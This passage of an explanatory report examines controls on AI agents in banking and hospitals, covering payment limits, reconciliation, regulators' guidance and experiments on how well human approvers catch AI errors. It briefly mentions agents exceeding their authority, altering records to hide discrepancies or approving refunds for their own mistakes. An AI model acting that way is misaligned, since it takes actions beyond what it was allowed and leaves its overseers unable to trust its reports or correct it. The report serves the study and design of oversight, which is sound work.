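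Giving the model two logins would satisfy a rule that requires two accounts, but it wouldn't make the second check independent. Using another company's model for that check is better, though both models may fail to detect the same forged invoice. The checker also needs its own evidence, for example an account number from the bank's register instead of from the first agent's message. A human approver also relies on the agent's account of the payment if the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, so the bank should generate that screen from the payment itself.

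**Transaction limits** transfer well to agents if the bank's payment software enforces them and the agent can't edit them. The bank needs limits on the daily total and on new payees as well as on each payment, because an agent can work much faster than a clerk. With only a £500 limit on each payment, an agent making one payment a minute could send £30,000 in an hour.

In reconciliation, the bank compares its ledger with the payment network's records and investigates any differences. This catches a transfer that the agent reported but never sent, or one that it sent twice and recorded once. It doesn't catch a transfer to the wrong person if both records show the same wrong account. An agent can help explain the differences, but it must not be able to alter either set of records to make them match.

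**Reversing entries.** A bank corrects a ledger by adding an opposite entry, so that the mistake and its correction both stay visible. This works just as well for an agent's mistakes. Between two accounts at the same bank, the reversal can put everything back if the money is still there. If the £10,000 has gone to a stranger at another bank, however, the correction moves the loss without removing it:

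| Event | Customer's balance | Bank's money | Loss carried by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the mistaken transfer | Falls by £10,000 | Falls by £10,000 | None |
| The bank refunds the customer | Rises by £10,000 | No change | £10,000 |
| The other bank returns the money | No change | Rises by £10,000 | None |

The third event may never happen, so an agent that is allowed to post reversing entries can also spend the bank's money. It shouldn't be able to approve refunds for its own mistakes.

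### What banks and vendors report

Most bank agents seem to have little write authority so far. In a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. The Legal 500 reports that these agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out, which suggests they were on rungs 1 and 2. The survey describes only the firms that took part.

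The banks' own statements, reported in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), don't establish that any of their agents could post to a ledger. NatWest described testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, but analysing a complaint doesn't require permission to pay compensation. Lloyds had announced a pilot for employees. JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work but declined to comment on plans for customer-facing ones.

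In September 2026, GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell collected what GoCardless calls Britain's first live payment between bank accounts through an AI agent. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) explains that the agent discusses a donation in a chat and sets up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect money. The donor then confirms it on a GoCardless payment page inside the chat. The agent is on rung 3 because nothing happens without that confirmation.

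Mistakes are also easier to undo with Direct Debit than with a savings transfer, since donors can cancel at any time and a guarantee protects them against mistaken collections. GoCardless hypothesised that bank-to-bank payments suit agents best, and it considers this "validated". But it sells such payments, and its account of the trial gives no error rate and no comparison with card payments.

Some companies outside Britain appear to have gone further. Mills cites the American investment platform Robinhood, which lets customers connect their own agents to trade and to spend by credit card. He also reports that Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February 2026. That figure does not show how many customers confirmed each payment or later disputed it.

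### Guidance from supervisors

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out the regulator's expectations for companies that develop or deploy agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible even if another company built the system. The firm must understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs while running.

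Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions and what liabilities would follow. A bank could therefore reasonably refuse the savings agent's transfer, but if it accepts, it still has no formula for dividing a loss.

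Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict which tools and data an agent can use, and to require human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Basing approval on the action suits a ledger better than basing it on the user's role, because a transfer to a stranger would need approval while one between the customer's own accounts might not. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, proposed guidelines that also cover agents. Under these, financial firms would list their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

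American supervisors have mostly started from existing duties. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have people independent of the developers challenge their models. Their guidance concerned models that produce estimates, such as a borrower's risk of default, so a bank that followed it would still need payment controls for an agent. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and leave a trail that is hard to audit.

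The FCA's next step is a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (October 2026). The FCA also plans to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. If banks had to report each transfer that a limit blocked and the number attempted, the FCA could compare how often different agents try to exceed their authority. It would still need to sample completed transfers to find mistakes the limits missed.

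## What experiments and usage data show about human approval

Requiring a customer to approve each savings transfer, or a doctor to release staged orders, prevents errors only if that person notices them. Approval rates and the physician agreement rates in Utah don't measure how often reviewers notice errors, because a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would also produce a high rate. Researchers measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

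### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment on treating acute respiratory failure. Of 259 clinicians, 125 saw a model's inaccurate predictions, while 134 used a version that withheld them. Those who saw the inaccurate predictions chose treatments less accurately than clinicians working without AI. They treated more patients unnecessarily and left more patients without treatment they needed.

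Withholding the wrong predictions restored overall accuracy, but the clinicians still left too many patients untreated. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is a problem for escalation, which also gives a person the cases the system has no answer for. Only clinicians who were new to AI showed the effect.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring figures from a trial in which eight pathologists read the same lung samples with and without an AI model, four weeks apart. Overall, they were more accurate with the model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 per cent), and 12 of those 120 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have misread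 some of those samples without help too. The model's errors also occurred naturally, and some may have been easy to see.

Wrong automated advice can lead to prescribing errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of automated heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners. In another study the article cites, wrong alerts in electronic prescribing software increased prescribing errors.

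People usually have good reason to rely on such systems. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made participants about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds) to make the right decision. Incorrect support made them less accurate than they were on their own.

People can also defer to advice they think came from another person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. A hospital that replaced its ordering agent with a hurried junior doctor would still need a senior doctor to check the orders.

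### Experience, training and explanations

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, details the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
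|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Because the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, part of the gap may come from right suggestions improving the score. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. That makes the result more worrying, since so many errors might be expected to make readers more cautious.

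*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a smaller simulation with written breast-imaging cases, in which doctors at the higher of two training levels had much lower odds of following wrong AI estimates (odds ratio 0.09). The sample was small, and nobody read actual images.

Both results concern medical training, which isn't the same as a course on the dangers of AI. Evidence from outside medicine suggests that people can learn to resist incorrect advice without learning to accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public. Cadets followed incorrect AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public did so 9.0 per cent of the time. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets' background didn't seem to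 make them less reluctant to accept correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the experiment can't show what made them more careful.

Explanations have so far been a disappointing remedy for automation bias, though device regulators already attach importance to software that shows its reasons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong output. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians with rare blood diseases, but that biased output removed much of the benefit and adding the model's reasoning didn't restore it. A likely reason is that a model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

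The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when each correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A screen that lets a doctor release an order with one click but requires a written reason to reject it therefore discourages the doctor from rejecting wrong orders.

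### When the automation fails

Engineers studied this trade-off long before language models. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation tended to improve performance on routine work (an average correlation of +0.51) and worsen it when people had to take over after the automation broke down (−0.34).

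The pattern was sharper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. Going from showing a doctor a low potassium result to filling in the order is a similar step, so these results are a reason to take it seriously even though the doctor still signs. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and resuming a task by hand is different from spotting a wrong dose in a pending order.

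Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such results predict much about complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple systems. A hospital would do better to test its own staff than to rely on a correlation from 2014.

### How often users approve an agent's actions

Data from AI coding agents cover far more decisions than any experiment. The AI company Anthropic analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, users must approve each action. New users turned off individual approval completely in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the experienced users had roughly 750 sessions of experience.

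Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because people who found the agent unreliable stopped using it before they became experienced.

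Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for the work ahead.

A 97 per cent approval rate does not show how well users catch bad requests unless the share of bad requests is also known. If 3 per cent of the requests were bad, users could have caught all of them. If 6 per cent were bad, they caught at most half, and if 30 per cent were bad, at most a tenth.

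Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

Fatigue or habit probably explains much of that fall. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who clicked fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the figures to justify replacing individual approvals with an automated check.

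The contrast between plans and single actions may be the more useful finding for a hospital. Users presumably had opinions about how to do the job, whereas a request to run one command gave them little to think about. A doctor might also give more thought to a patient's whole treatment plan for the day than to nine separate requests to release an order. But plans may also get more rejections because they contain more to dislike, so a hospital would have to use planted errors to test whether doctors catch more mistakes when reviewing whole plans before relying on this approach.

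### What coding data say about patient charts and ledgers

In a sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's models, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For an agent that sends bank transfers to other people, the share would be close to 100 per cent. Software developers can often restore an earlier version of a file, so it is reasonable to let a coding agent work and interrupt it if it makes a mistake. With an agent that orders medication, it is too late to interrupt after the agent has committed a dose.

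Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering. Healthcare and finance each made up no more than a few per cent, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real. Anthropic also used its own model to judge each action's risk, reversibility and human involvement. The model classified 73 per cent of actions as having some human involvement, but this figure does not measure how carefully people checked them.

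Approvers also differ in their incentives and feedback. A developer usually checks work for their own project and soon notices if it doesn't run. A pharmacist checks orders for strangers and may never learn that one was wrong, which might make them less careful, although the risk of losing their licence over a mistake is a reason to expect more care. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were professionals too, so a licence alone isn't enough to ensure careful checking.

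The coding data can show how behaviour changes over thousands of approvals, which experiments with a few dozen cases can't. As people gain experience, they stop approving each action individually, and they can have a high approval rate while catching very few errors. A hospital should assume that its doctors may behave the same way until it has measured how they review.

### The arithmetic of review

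As with a bank's second checker, the share of entries still wrong after review is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed. Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's entries are wrong and reviewers catch half of them. A better version then gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch a tenth of its errors. The last column adds the case of a bad update that nobody has noticed.

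| Per 10,000 entries | First version | Better version | After a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| Caught | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong after review | 100 (1%) | 45 (0.45%) | 360 (3.6%) |
| Entries read for each error caught | 100 | 2,000 | 250 |

Patients are safer with the better version than with the first, but nearly all of that safety comes from the software. Reviewers only reduce the number of wrong entries from 50 to 45. If the new version's error rate were about 1.1 per cent, a little over half the old rate, the less attentive reviewers would leave as many wrong entries as they did with the first version.

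On these figures, a hospital could argue for dropping prior approval, since 10,000 approvals prevent only five errors. That is a good argument for telephone numbers, but for opioid doses it depends on which five errors the reviewers catch. If they miss small discrepancies but notice a tenfold overdose, those five may account for most of the harm the errors would have caused. Without prior approval, the hospital would also lose a chance to notice the bad update, though reviewers who catch 40 errors in 10,000 entries may take a while to realise that something has changed.

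Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct entries. In the first version, 9,800 of the 10,000 entries are correct. If reviewers wrongly reject 3 per cent of those, they block 294 correct entries while stopping 100 wrong ones. Blocking a correct entry can delay treatment, which hardly matters for a vitamin but might for an antibiotic. A hospital that records only the errors its reviewers catch, and not the correct entries they block, will overestimate how much they help.

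### How much time a reviewer has

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* in an interview that overseers often work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*). The time limit alone can determine how many errors they are able to catch.

Suppose a pharmacist has four hours a day to review an agent's orders and needs three minutes to check each one against the chart, which is enough time for 80 orders. Suppose also that a proper check catches 80 per cent of errors, and that the pharmacist releases any orders beyond those 80 unread.

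| Orders staged each day | Share the pharmacist can check | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 80% |
| 160 | 50% | 40% |
| 400 | 20% | 16% |
| 800 | 10% | 8% |

The pharmacist is equally good in every row. To keep the catch rate at 80 per cent with 400 orders a day, the hospital needs five pharmacists with four hours each. If it can't afford them, it could have the pharmacist check all the dangerous-drug orders and only a sample of the rest, as long as it doesn't describe the unchecked orders as reviewed. Spreading the four hours evenly over 400 orders would leave 36 seconds for each, which may be worse than checking 80 of them properly.

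Harder cases take much longer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. They averaged 519 seconds per case with a language model, or about seven cases an hour, and 565 seconds without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians were consulting a model rather than checking a finished entry, and a routine renewal needs less thought than a diagnosis. But if approvers spend only a tenth of the time on difficult cases that the decisions used to take, they have probably stopped making the decisions themselves.

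Time pressure can make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated what share of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Under time pressure they gave in to wrong AI advice about as often as before, but their estimates were further from the truth. A manager who counted only how often staff deferred to wrong advice would have missed this effect.

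### Green's case against relying on an overseer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws in them. First, they assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Second, requiring oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a person makes them look safe.

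The second flaw affects who gets blamed. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, and the office tells an official to approve each refusal. When a family loses its income, the vendor can say the software only made a recommendation, and the office can say an official made the decision. The official may have had about a minute for the file and no way to see how the software reached its result. Green considers the human step worse than useless in such cases because it protects the organisations that chose the software.

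Robodebt is consistent with part of this evidence, since the officers who applied its unlawful rule by hand didn't correct it. A nominal approval also may not count as human involvement under European data protection law.

Green doubts that training or explanations can fix the problem, and later experiments largely support him on explanations. He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

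People do catch some errors. The lung pathologists adopted few of their model's mistakes, and phoning a few of the accused would have exposed Michigan's faulty fraud findings. Human review is weaker in some settings than in others, and it should work better when the reviewer has independent evidence and enough time. Green's proposal would let an agency rely on its reviewers if it could show that they catch errors at a good rate.

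Another objection is that institutional oversight may be just as nominal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt and was satisfied with the debts' accuracy, and Canadian departments score their own systems. An agency that wants to adopt a system can produce a weak study of its reviewers as easily as a weak study of its software. Green's case for requiring evidence is stronger than the case for expecting institutions to judge it well.

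At present, a hospital that wants to move its potassium agent from rung 3 to rung 5 has to show that the agent is accurate. If Green is right, before the hospital relied on doctors' approvals at rung 3, it should also have had to show that those approvals caught errors.

### Making review work

A reviewer can record an independent judgement before seeing the AI's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells first without AI advice and then with it. In 560 assisted assessments, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25 per cent, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a correct judgement 38 times. Judging first doesn't prevent people from deferring to wrong advice (about 7 per cent of assessments), but it makes each change visible, so a colleague can review only those 67. The experiment had no group that saw the advice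 first, so it can't show whether judging first reduced the deference. Judging first takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for dangerous drugs or a random sample.

Planted errors can measure how well reviewers work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that contain significant errors and blocking those proposals before they take effect. Anthropic's test shows that this is feasible on a large scale. A hospital needs many planted errors to get a useful estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 27 to 73 per cent. If they catch 50 out of 100, it narrows to 40 to 60 per cent. A hospital that plants one error per 100 entries needs 10,000 entries to reach 100 planted errors, which suggests testing a ward's staff together rather than each doctor separately.

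Planting errors may also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 0.5 per cent of real entries are wrong and the hospital plants another 1 per cent, reviewers meet three times as many errors as they otherwise would. That might keep them alert, which is good for patients, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also suggests tracking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect. It suggests checking a sample of the reviews as well. If approvals are a formality, the system's real level of autonomy is higher than the official one. A bank whose clerks release everything within two seconds should treat its agent as on rung 5 or above, even if its policy puts it lower. These measures take less effort than planting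 errors but are easier to misread, because a clerk can leave a payment open for a minute without reading it.

Limits on reviewers' workload follow from the arithmetic, but the studies here support them only indirectly. In the time-pressure experiment, errors became larger but not more frequent, and the labelling experiment varied how much effort each correction took, not the number of cases. A trial could settle this fairly easily by giving comparable reviewers 80, 160 or 400 entries a day, with the same share of planted errors at each workload.

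A hospital could also use a second AI system as the reviewer, since it wouldn't get tired. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* tested a medical imaging agent by giving it false findings after it had stated its own view, and the agent's response depended on the supposed source of the findings. A hospital therefore needs to test an AI reviewer with planted errors as much as it does a doctor.

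None of this helps reviewers without the authority to refuse, such as the assessors of older Australians' care needs. Other reviewers have the formal power to refuse, but each rejection delays a patient, lengthens the queue or requires an explanation to a manager. The experiments described here didn't test the effect of such pressure. Participants could usually reject bad advice without consequences at work, so reviewers on a busy ward may well catch a smaller share of errors.
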